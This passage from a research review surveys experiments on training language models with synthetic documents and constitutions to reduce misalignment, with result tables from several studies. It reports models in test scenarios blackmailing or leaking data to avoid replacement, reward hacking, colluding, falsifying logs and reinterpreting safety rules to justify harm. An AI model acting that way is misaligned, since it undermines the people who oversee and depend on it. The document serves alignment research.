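Tice and colleagues also took the model trained on ordinary text and continued its pretraining for 1 billion tokens, half of them replay, before applying the same SFT and DPO as for the others. This variant is the most useful part of the study for anyone starting from a finished base model. The next table gives misaligned choices on the article questions, before and after post-training. The last column uses a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

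| Synthetic documents | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None, text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Positive, throughout training | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Positive, continued pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Negative, throughout training | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
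| Negative, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Negative, continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Without a system prompt, using positive documents throughout training scored two points better than continued pretraining, but with the system prompt the two scores were almost identical. Continued pretraining used 500 million synthetic tokens, while training with documents throughout used 5.5 billion. On the textbook questions, without a system prompt, the results were 9.6% for documents throughout, 12.6% for continued pretraining and 29.2% for no documents.

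After identical post-training, the model that continued on documents showing AI systems behaving well was about 20 percentage points less misaligned than the ordinary model. This is the best evidence in the study that continued pretraining can help a small model. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model that continued on negative documents got the same amount and ended at 45.7% misalignment. However, Tice and colleagues did not train a control on 1 billion tokens of ordinary text.

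Post-training also undid part of the gain. The continued model rose from 0.9% to 15.2%, while the ordinary model fell from 44.7% to 34.9%. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the two kinds of safety data. Their documents were about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, whereas the post-training examples were mostly about refusing toxic or dangerous requests. A developer could presumably do better by writing post-training examples on the same subjects as the documents, but the researchers did not try this. They also did not test whether the documents would reduce the number of safety examples needed to reach a given score.

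The negative documents helped when they were spread throughout training, leaving the post-trained model at 26.9%, compared with 34.9% for the model without any synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour clearly is easier to train away from it, which is the explanation Li, Chen and colleagues gave for toxic forum posts. But negative documents added only in midtraining or continued pretraining left the model worse than the one without synthetic documents. These results give a developer adding text to a finished checkpoint no reason to include stories of AI misbehaviour without comment.

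The margins of error that Tice and colleagues report cover only different ways of presenting the question, so they don't measure how much the results of a second training run would differ. A 20-point difference is probably still real.

#### Would it work on a stronger base model?

The checkpoint had trained on only about 550 billion tokens before the extra documents, so the relative dose (curated tokens divided by all earlier training tokens) was about 0.09%. For Olmo 3 7B, which trained on about 6 trillion tokens, the same documents would be a dose of about 0.008%. The effect may be much weaker on a checkpoint from so late in training, as with the safety text that Lu and colleagues tested.

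Such a model may also have less to gain. Tice and colleagues gave their questions to the finished Olmo 3 7B, which had no special documents of this kind. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, the same as their continued model. The older Olmo 2 7B did so 17.3% of the time, and only 7.7% with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, which was better than any of the models trained on unfiltered text with positive documents. Llama 2 7B did much worse without a prompt, at 44.1%. The comparison is loose because these models had far more pretraining than the experimental ones and differ from them in many other ways. Still, ordinary training can reach the same score on this test, and nobody has shown that the documents would improve a model that already does this well.

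### Costs and side effects

Tice and colleagues also tested the post-trained models on seven general benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No documents | Text about AI removed | Positive throughout | Positive in midtraining | Positive in continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53% | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85% | 83% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| GSM8K (word problems in arithmetic) | 35% | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
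| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66% | 65% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 11% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| CUTE (letters and spelling) | 33% | 28% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| Average | 49% | 48% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

The researchers describe the drop in benchmark scores as minimal, which is fair for the average but less so for some individual scores. With positive documents throughout training, scores fell 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA. PIQA questions have two options, so the resulting 55% is not far above guessing. Scores fell less overall with continued pretraining, but general knowledge dropped 6 points.

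It's hard to say whether the documents caused these losses. The MMLU score stayed at 52% after continued training on negative documents, and also after continued training on positive documents starting from the model trained without text about AI. If the extra stage itself damaged general knowledge, those models should have lost it too. Ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the pattern, but only repeated runs would show whether it does.

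Tice and colleagues found hardly any difference between the models on a questionnaire about personality traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. Positive documents lowered base-model scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference. The documents were about AI systems in high-stakes situations and seem to have changed little besides behavior in those situations.

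Tice and colleagues also tested whether the improvement would survive benign fine-tuning. They trained the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and all of them stayed at about the same level of misalignment. In an early draft, the researchers had reported that after about 120 million tokens the ordinary model moved back towards its old behaviour, while the model trained on positive documents did not. They dropped this claim because the pattern disappeared in the larger experiment.

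*Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* (2026), an enthusiastic survey of this research, overstates the experiment's evidence that good pretraining protects a model from later fine-tuning. The ordinary model did not get worse after fine-tuning either, and the fine-tuning data included questions in the same format as the test, which may have helped keep the answers stable. Positive documents gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning on harmful advice.

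### Stories compared with case studies

Much of the popular interest in this idea is about fiction, and one group received a $5,000 grant to generate stories about helpful AI. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of such stories in midtraining, using models whose training data had the ordinary text about AI removed. One collection contained 5,219 long rewrites of public-domain fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a newly invented token.

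Both collections did much worse than the synthetic documents written from the evaluation questions. The stories with the invented name helped somewhat when the prompt told the model it was that character. This suggests that a model can associate good conduct with a particular name and does not automatically extend it to "AI assistant".

Tice and colleagues offer two explanations for why short case studies worked better than long stories. Most of a long story's tokens go to plot and scenery, whereas a case study is almost entirely about what the AI did and why. The case studies also resembled the test, which the researchers say may be the main reason for the difference. That possibility weakens the headline result too. The researchers did not have a fair comparison, which would use stories and case studies about the same situations.

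There is also a logical objection to any document that shows an AI behaving well. A commenter on *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise* pointed out that an AI that is only pretending to be good would behave in the same way. Suppose $h_1$ is the hypothesis that the AI in the documents $D$ is good, and $h_2$ is the hypothesis that it is pretending. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid D)}{P(h_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid h_1)}{P(D \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

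If both hypotheses predict the documents equally well, the middle fraction is 1, and reading more of them changes nothing.

The survey's author replied that training text could include AI systems that have many safe opportunities to betray people, over many years, and never do. Such behavior is harder to explain as pretending. The case studies by Tice and colleagues partly address the objection because they describe the AI's motives as well as its actions. The objection matters most for models able to plan a long deception, and tests of a 6.9B model on two-option questions provide little evidence about those.

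### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

Tice and colleagues' experiments stopped at SFT and DPO. Many current models then go through a long stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, which could undo the documents' effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by Korbak and colleagues (March 2026), tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size, so the result is a check on the small-model evidence but may not apply directly to small models.

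The researchers started from an existing pretrained checkpoint. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents by Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of negative documents. A third copy skipped this stage. They used no replay. O'Brien, a co-author of the 6.9B study, has warned that continued training without replay can lead to incoherence and forgetting. All three models had similar science and programming scores at the end, so there was no obvious damage here.

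Each copy then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. This made it easier to see what the documents did on their own, but it leaves out the usual case, where later safety training could strengthen or override their effect.

Each test was further removed from the content of the documents than the last. On the multiple-choice questions from the 6.9B study, the model trained on positive documents did best, followed by the model trained on no documents and then the one trained on negative documents, as expected. All three had much higher scores than the 6.9B models, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences shrank further on the textbook questions.

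The models trained on positive and negative documents performed similarly on most of seven chat tests, including tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and willingness to remove safety checks. The model trained on positive documents did better in a scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone who plans to replace it, while the one trained on negative documents did better on a set of difficult decisions about human well-being. Both did at least as well on every chat test as the model trained without these documents.

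The last group were agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over several steps. Some measured covert rule-breaking, and others used programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on positive documents did best on tests about colluding with other AI systems and falsifying logs, and worst on a test about checking long documents.

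*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained to follow a written constitution, cites these results as evidence that some effects fade under capabilities training, and Baines and colleagues summarise them similarly. But Cameron Tice, in a reply to OpenAI's post, stressed that differences on the multiple-choice questions had survived heavy reinforcement learning. Tice also pointed to the benefits in chat, especially early in reinforcement learning, and to better results on the agentic tests most similar to the documents. The dataset had taken about three days to make for a narrow experiment, and Tice expected a better one to have larger effects.

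The disagreement here is smaller than it seems. As Tice says, the effect persisted in the setting that resembled the documents. But developers care about what a model does in real conversations and tasks, where the content of the documents made little consistent difference. Tice accepts that generalising from descriptions of good behaviour to agentic tasks is harder.

### Good conduct or a prominent topic

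If documents about bad AI help as much as documents about good AI, the model can't simply be imitating the characters. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds make alignment failures more salient, meaning more prominent in how the model represents a situation. Later training could then teach good behaviour more efficiently, because the model already represents the relevant distinctions. Tice agreed that salience probably explains most of the effect in OpenAI's experiment.

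The two explanations make different predictions. Let $M_+$, $M_-$ and $M_0$ be the rates of misaligned choices after positive documents, negative documents and no documents. The effect of content is the gap between the two kinds of document,

$$C = M_- - M_+,$$

and a rough measure of the effect of topic is how much the two kinds help on average,

$$S = M_0 - \frac{M_+ + M_-}{2}.$$

If the model learns to imitate the AI systems it reads about, $C$ should be large. If the documents only make the topic prominent, $C$ should be near zero and $S$ should be positive. The second measure is rough because it assumes that good and bad examples have equal and opposite effects.

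OpenAI's chat results fit the salience explanation, since both kinds of documents helped somewhat and there was little consistent difference between them. But salience can't be the whole explanation for small models, at least on questions that resemble the documents. For the 6.9B models with continued pretraining, after SFT and DPO and without a system prompt, $C$ is about 31 percentage points and $S$ about 4, so content clearly mattered more. For the 6.9B models with documents spread throughout training, $C$ is about 14 points and $S$ about 15.

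Hu and colleagues had found weaker evidence of the same effect a year earlier. In their largest model, documents describing Claude as a reward hacker raised the share of answers containing reasoning about how to get reward from 0.5% to 7.3%. Documents saying that Claude does not reward hack also raised it, to 2.2%, even though they reduced reward hacking itself. Hu and colleagues attributed this increase to documents in the second group that presented following the user's wishes as the best way to get reward. Text that warns against a behaviour still has to describe it, and a small model may learn to discuss the behaviour more readily than it learns to avoid it.

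OpenAI's experiment did not test salience properly, because the model that didn't get the documents had no extra training at that stage. The benefit in chat might have come from training on 340 million tokens of clearly written text, whatever its subject. A control trained on, say, articles about gardening would separate the two explanations. OpenAI's researchers also say the documents might make a model better at recognising safety tests, which would raise its scores without changing how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

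### Writing the assistant into ordinary text

Another kind of document is meant to tie good conduct more closely to the assistant role. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Jiao and colleagues trained 1.7B-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and added short comments to 10% of the documents. Half of these documents were harmful and half harmless. In each comment, an assistant responds in the first person to the surrounding text, following a written set of values. A special token precedes each comment and later marks the start of the assistant's replies in chat. The assistant role therefore appears throughout ordinary web text, instead of only in articles about AI.

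After the model trained on documents with comments was fine-tuned on answers that cite the same values, an average of 1.7% of attacks on it succeeded across five safety tests, 63% fewer than for a model trained on the same documents without comments. The benefit was about as large when the fine-tuning data was more ordinary, provided that the chat format used the same token for the assistant as the training documents did. When the researchers used a different token, the benefit disappeared, and the model was slightly less safe than the ordinary one.

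Minder and colleagues also removed one of the written values from the fine-tuning data and asked questions to which it applied. The models still cited it in 4% to 41% of their answers, depending on which value was removed. The model without comments never cited it, but it couldn't have, since its training data never included the value. Citing a principle is also easier than acting on it. The result with the changed token is more informative, because the values were in the model's weights whether or not the token changed, but fine-tuning failed to connect them to the assistant when it did. Anyone who trains a small base model on such text would need to keep the assistant's token the same through fine-tuning, and a later user who switches to another chat format could lose the benefit without noticing.

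## Documents that explain rules and the reasons behind them

Minder and colleagues added an assistant's comments to web pages. The comments followed a written set of values, which the model had to infer from them. A developer can also explain the values directly. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, which describe at length how their models should behave. A language model can turn such a text into thousands of articles, memos and forum posts about the rules, and another model can train on these before it sees any examples of the rules in use. After its disappointing test of stories about AI, OpenAI listed documents that teach a model about its own spec among the kinds still to be tried.

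### Examples that fit more than one rule

Fine-tuning on examples has a weakness known as underspecification: the same examples can fit several different rules. A model that has seen only that 2 and 2 give 4, and that 0 and 0 give 0, could have learned to add or to multiply. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) describes this as a tie. Let $\theta_{\text{true}}$ be a model that follows the intended rule and $\theta_{\text{spurious}}$ one that follows some other rule. On a small training set $D$, it can happen that

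$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{true}}; D) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{spurious}}; D).$$

Adding thousands more examples of the same kind would not break the tie. That takes an example on which the rules disagree, such as 2 and 3. Such examples are easy to find in arithmetic but much harder to find in safety training. Suppose a model learns from a thousand conversations to refuse requests for help with fraud. It may have learned to avoid harming people, or only to refuse requests that sound like the ones in those conversations. The difference will show in a situation that the training data doesn't cover because the developer did not think of it.

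Text the model reads beforehand could decide which rule it learns. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are two rules, $D$ is the fine-tuning data and $K$ is the earlier text, then

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid D, K)}{P(r_2 \mid D, K)} = \frac{P(D \mid r_1)}{P(D \mid r_2)} \times \frac{P(r_1 \mid K)}{P(r_2 \mid K)}.$$

When both rules fit the examples equally well, any preference that the earlier text created remains unchanged after fine-tuning. This is only an analogy, because a neural network doesn't calculate these probabilities, but it suggests where the method is weak. Each example on which the rules disagree multiplies the middle fraction, so a few of them could outweigh a large amount of earlier text. In stress tests by Baines and colleagues, a small share of conflicting examples did outweigh it.

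### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The explanation in one spec was that the model values things that are affordable and easy to get, while the explanation in the other was that it values things associated with American culture. They then generated synthetic documents from each spec and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

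Both copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning on chats in which the assistant states its cheese preferences. These chats fit either explanation, as well as a third, that the model likes certain cheeses but has no wider values.

The test covered subjects that never came up in the chats. The model with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The model with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The difference held on average over four training runs. Both models had the same fine-tuning, so the difference must come from the documents.

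The order of the stages probably helps. A base model has not yet learned which assistant it is supposed to be. Continued pretraining first trains it on documents about Llama's values, and instruction tuning then teaches it that it is Llama.

This experiment alone does not show how the documents affect a model. Training on a lot of text about affordability might make a model favour cheap things whatever training comes next. A more interesting possibility is that the documents change what a model learns from the cheese chats. Li, Wichers and colleagues have some evidence for this, because models trained on the documents but not the chats showed weaker preferences than models trained on both.

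Baines and colleagues put this to a stricter test when they repeated the experiment on six open models. Let $T(d, c)$ be how strongly a model shows the value in question, where $d$ is 1 if it trained on the documents and $c$ is 1 if it trained on the cheese chats. They calculated

$$I = \big[T(1,1) - T(0,1)\big] - \big[T(1,0) - T(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the documents when the chats follow, and the second is their effect without the chats. A positive $I$ means that the documents and chats together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The table gives $I$ in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

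| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.3) | 16.0 (11.0 to 21.0) |
| Gemma | 11.5 (6.9 to 16.2) | 4.3 (0.4 to 8.1) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | 9.2 (4.9 to 13.6) |
| Qwen | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.8) | 2.0 (−2.9 to 6.9) |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 (13.9 to 26.0) | 1.0 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Granite | 8.4 (3.9 to 12.9) | 6.2 (1.9 to 10.6) |

Six of the twelve results are clearly positive, one is marginal and the other five could be zero. Baines and colleagues call the effects "small and inconsistent". Llama had the strongest America effect, but its affordability documents did no better than the cheese chats alone, which contradicts half of the original finding. Baines and colleagues did not have all of the original data and scoring code, and they trained each version only once, so differences in method may explain part of the disagreement.

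The evidence is much stronger for the simpler effect, which is that documents describing a value can push a model towards it. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the America documents produced more pro-American answers without the cheese chats than with them. Whether such documents also change what the model learns from ambiguous examples seems to depend on the model and the value.

### From cheese to blackmail

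Li, Wichers and colleagues also tested for agentic misalignment, which is harmful action by an AI system carrying out a task with tools. They used two models well above the small range, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 32B. In the test, the model manages a company's email and finds messages indicating that it may be replaced. It could prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment covered self-preservation and protecting one's goals at any cost. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in ordinary conversation, so they were very different from the test, where the model has to read through many messages,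 use tools and accept its own replacement.

The main comparison was with fine-tuning on answers that include written-out reasoning about the spec, a method based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment. The table gives the share of misaligned actions, first as Li, Wichers and colleagues reported it, then as Baines and colleagues remeasured it on the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, repeat | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, repeat |
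|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The results hold up well. Baines and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5 and got 6% with the documents and 44% without. The documents account for most of the improvement in Qwen2.5, but in Qwen3 the examples alone produced most of it. Adding the documents improved Qwen3's result by another seven points in the original measurement and only three in the repeat.

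The documents also made it less important to train on written reasoning. Both models did better when trained on the documents and then on examples without reasoning than when trained only on examples with reasoning. Some developers want to avoid training a model's reasoning directly, because they hope to read it for signs of misbehaviour and training could make it less honest.

This result differs from continued pretraining of a small model in both model size and starting point. For the agentic test, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on the documents to test whether the method could repair models that people already use. This is synthetic document fine-tuning, whereas the cheese experiment continued from a base model. The gain could be larger or smaller in a base model.

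### Fewer fine-tuning examples

This study also addresses the second meaning of "easier to align", that a model needs fewer examples to reach a given standard. Li, Wichers and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. At every number of examples, the models trained on the documents took fewer misaligned actions than those that were not. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same level if it had been trained on the documents. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning and 10 times fewer with it.

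The advantage shrank when there was more training data. With enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 took almost no misaligned actions with or without the documents, so the test could no longer measure a difference. Li, Wichers and colleagues think this suggests the method may add little to pipelines with a lot of reasoning training. Each point on these curves comes from a single training run, so the multiples are rough.

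The documents also save less computation than the reduction in examples suggests. If an example averages 500 tokens, 80,000 examples contain 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents. Replacing examples with documents is still worthwhile for a developer who has a short list of principles and few trustworthy examples of them, which is common when fine-tuning a small model on a small budget.

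### Reasons and more detailed rules

Developers disagree about what a spec should contain. A clear list of rules leaves less room for interpretation, but nobody can write a rule for every case. A model trained on the reason for a rule might handle cases the rule doesn't mention, but it might also use a vague reason to justify breaking the rule.

Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons and values behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules until the spec was as long as the second. They trained the two Qwen models on the same number of tokens for each spec. Adding reasons and adding subrules both reduced misaligned actions compared with the rules alone.

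The clearest difference was in "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets one of its safety rules to justify doing harm. The rate was 20% in Qwen2.5 and 6% in Qwen3 with bare rules, 12% and 2% with subrules, and 2% and 0% with reasons. So part of the problem with training on a bare rule is that it gives the model new wording it can use to justify harm, and explaining the rule's purpose seems to make this harder.

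A later experiment on a 20B model did not find this benefit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* compared bare rules, rules that bind the model because its constitution assigns them, and rules grounded in a value. None of the three reduced agentic misalignment, and there was little difference between them. The value was loyalty to American interests, from which the constitution derived the rule against causing harm. That is an odd reason to avoid harming people, so the experiment may not show whether better reasons would help.

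Reasons also matter in the fine-tuning examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model of unpublished size, on about 10,000 examples of an AI system passing up a chance to misbehave. The scenarios were much like those in the test, but the rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an instruction to think about ethics and values, and removed the instruction before training. In these new examples, the assistant acted just as well as before but also explained its actions, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

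### A constitution at 120 billion parameters

Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026) ran the largest open test of training on documents about a full constitution, a method they call constitutional midtraining. They extracted 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a corpus of 394 million tokens about them. They then continued training the base version of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120B model, on parts of this corpus mixed with general pretraining data. They trained a control model on the general data alone.

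The researchers tested the models after midtraining, after SFT, and after benign fine-tuning on arithmetic word problems. In one scenario, the model could resort to blackmail. The models trained on the constitution blackmailed less than the control at all three stages, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points, although SFT made every model, including the control, more likely to blackmail. The models trained on the constitution also kept an advantage on questions about AI safety, including topics outside the corpus, and their scores on general benchmarks were no worse.

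Other gains disappeared after SFT. Right after midtraining, the models trained on the constitution did better when a user pushed back over two turns and when two values conflicted. They were also more consistent between prompts that said someone was monitoring them and prompts that said nobody was.

Cho and colleagues suggest that the documents set a model's default behaviour but do not prepare it to resist pressure. This fits most of the results, but not the blackmail scenario, where the gain lasted even though the model was under pressure. An equally plausible explanation is that the documents help more with dramatic choices that have an obvious right answer than with difficult ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

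It also lacks a control that received the same content through SFT, so the 18 points could come from the constitution itself, regardless of when in training the model saw it. This matters to developers deciding whether to add a training stage, because fine-tuning on conversations about the constitution would be simpler and would work on models that have already finished midtraining.

### Documents and demonstrations together

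Kutasov and colleagues ran part of that comparison at Anthropic. They took several sets of documents about Claude's constitution and rewrote each set as chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the chats, and gave fewer made-up details about it. The gap between the two formats was much smaller on open-ended questions, which test behaviour more than memory.

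Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents during pretraining, and learns from chats how to use that knowledge. If the chats contain facts the model hasn't seen before, it may learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about its values. Documents would then be good for teaching the model what the rules are, and example chats for teaching it to act on them.

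The best results came from combining documents about the constitution with stories about well-behaved AI. Training on a large set of both, followed by a small amount of general chat data, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers then trained smaller Haiku-class models with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The models that had started with documents stayed ahead throughout, and adding high-quality examples improved them further. However, this reinforcement learning encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents, and the effects of documents are most likely to last under that kind of training.

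The demonstrations did not have to resemble the test. In the most efficient set, a user describes an ethical dilemma they face and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test, and the model trained on the conversations also did better in a broader check of its behaviour.

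Even so, training on the documents did not fully carry over to the assistant. The models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the story gave the AI another name. Changing the assistant's token had a similar effect on Minder and colleagues' small models.

Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried the same combination on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026. They wrote a list of good traits, trained the model on documents describing a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned it on chats that demonstrate them. They then ran four safety tests, all unlike the training data. In one, a simulated patient tried to get the model to confirm a delusion, and in another, the model had strong incentives to break rules. Training on the chats improved the results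 on all four tests. Training on the documents improved most of them, and the gains from the two were often additive.

Training on documents taught the model to list the traits far better than training on chats did. But early versions could recite the traits and still failed to show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues had found that models which remembered more of the constitution also behaved better, and took this as a sign that the models had absorbed it. The Gemini result suggests that testing recall is not a substitute for testing behaviour.

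The Gemini researchers report that they spent weeks on the document stage without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. They suspect that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because documents added after post-training can erase basic chat skills. Their most successful trait list also explained how to weigh one trait against another and when a trait does not apply. If every document shows a trait in action, the model can learn to display it all the time. For example, after training on an early set of chats meant to teach it to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?"

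### Evidence below 10 billion parameters

The cheese experiment is the main evidence for small models. It shows that documents can influence which value an 8B base model learns from the same fine-tuning, but the setting was a toy one and replications by others had mixed results. The model gives up nothing by preferring affordable furniture, and the test includes no arguments or other reasons for it to abandon that preference.

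Other results suggest the effect is weaker in smaller models or when the text comes late in training. Minder and colleagues tested their 1.7B models, trained from scratch, on multiple-choice questions about following the written values, where guessing scores 25%. The model that had the assistant's comments from the start of training scored 37%, the one that had them only in midtraining scored 28%, and the one that had none scored 26%. In Baines and colleagues' ship-dispatching task, documents made no difference to a 4B Gemma model at any amount they tried.

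The large reductions in blackmail and sabotage all come from models of 32B and above, or from Claude and Gemini models of unpublished size. To misbehave in these tests, a model has to read a long series of emails, notice that it is about to be replaced and use a tool to act on it. A 7B or 8B model that can't do this will look safe only because it lacks the ability. The Gemini researchers had this problem with a much more capable model, which lost the ability to use its tools during training, so its failures looked like refusals. A fair test on a small model would have to include harmless tasks with the same emails and tools, and count a refusal as good behaviour only if the model can complete those tasks.

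## Fine-tuning that contradicts or omits what the documents taught

In most experiments with documents about rules, the fine-tuning examples agreed with the documents or at least did not contradict them. Real fine-tuning data can contradict the rules, because annotators make mistakes and a customer's data may reward something the developer forbids, and it never includes an example for every rule. Baines and colleagues designed their ship-dispatching task to test what happens in these cases. Their main results come from Gemma models of 12B and 27B parameters and from the 110B GLM-4.5-Air, so they serve as a check on the evidence from small models.

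### Profit or the charter

In the task, called Dispatch, a model acts as a clerk who assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk's motive could be either to maximize profit or to follow a charter that never mentions cost. The payment for a voyage is fixed, so the most profitable crew is the one with the lowest total quote. Under the charter, a crew qualifies only if its skill at least matches the difficulty of the voyage, it has made fewer than three voyages that week, and it has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry rank.

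One of the fine-tuning examples has a voyage of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors for five days. Five crews make offers. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and none of the others is above 3, so only Kest qualifies under the charter. Kest asks for 40 coins up front, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty:

$$40 + (20 \times 3 \times 5) + 65 = 405.$$

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, would cost 510, so the clerk would choose Kest under either motive. The example therefore doesn't show which motive the clerk has.

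The researchers change the prices to separate the motives. If Kest asked for 400 coins up front instead of 40, its total would be 765, or 1.5 times Uvara's. That is about the average price difference in the test. The charter would still require Kest, but a clerk who cares about profit would now choose Uvara.

Each model started from an existing base checkpoint and went through three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on memos, audit reports, newspaper articles and other documents about clerks who follow one of the two motives, mixed with an equal amount of general text. In the largest runs that included both motives, each set had 47.5 million tokens, repeated four times to make 190 million. Both sets came from the same list of titles and audiences. A control model trained on the same total amount of general text alone.
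2. Instruction tuning on 100 million tokens of ordinary assistant data.
3. Fine-tuning on 8,192 examples of the task, each with a one-line answer and no explanation.

The test then used new episodes in which the motives disagree.

### What 164 examples can undo

When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the outcome. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with episodes in which the motives conflict and the answer follows one of them. The table shows the share of test decisions in which GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew.

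| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| None (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

After fine-tuning on 164 examples favouring profit, the model trained on charter documents fell from 90% to 13% in faithfulness to the charter, and its lead over the control shrank from 53 points to 8. The Gemma models lost even more of their lead. The 27B model fell from 75% to 5%, below its control at 10%, and the 12B model fell from 65% to 9%, compared with 8% for its control.

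The effect was weaker in the opposite direction. The paper's main text describes a reversal there too, but in its full results, the GLM model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew (46% to 38%) after 164 examples favouring the charter. Its control chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time, so the profit documents still had a large effect. This was the only clear case of resistance to fine-tuning, and nearly every result comes from a single training run.

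A few thousand tokens of contrary answers were enough to override 190 million tokens of documents. The loss covered only the answers, which make up about 2% of each example, so the exact size of the contrary data matters little. The paper gives three figures for that size: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. It also says that each of the 164 examples has between 300 and 1,200 tokens, for a total of between about 49,000 and 197,000. The lowest figure is slightly too small, and either of the others is possible.

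Training on more documents hardly helped. With 1 billion tokens about the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed it 89% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning and 17% after the 2% contamination. The contaminated model also chose the charter's crew less often as that crew became more expensive, while the model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples kept choosing it. The contaminated model could still explain and endorse the charter in conversation about as well as before.

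Baines and colleagues also tried reminding the 27B model of the charter in the prompt. Mentioning the charter by name made no significant difference, but writing out its rules did. For a developer who controls the prompt, writing out the rules is much cheaper than adding another training stage.

#### Contrary examples in a safety test

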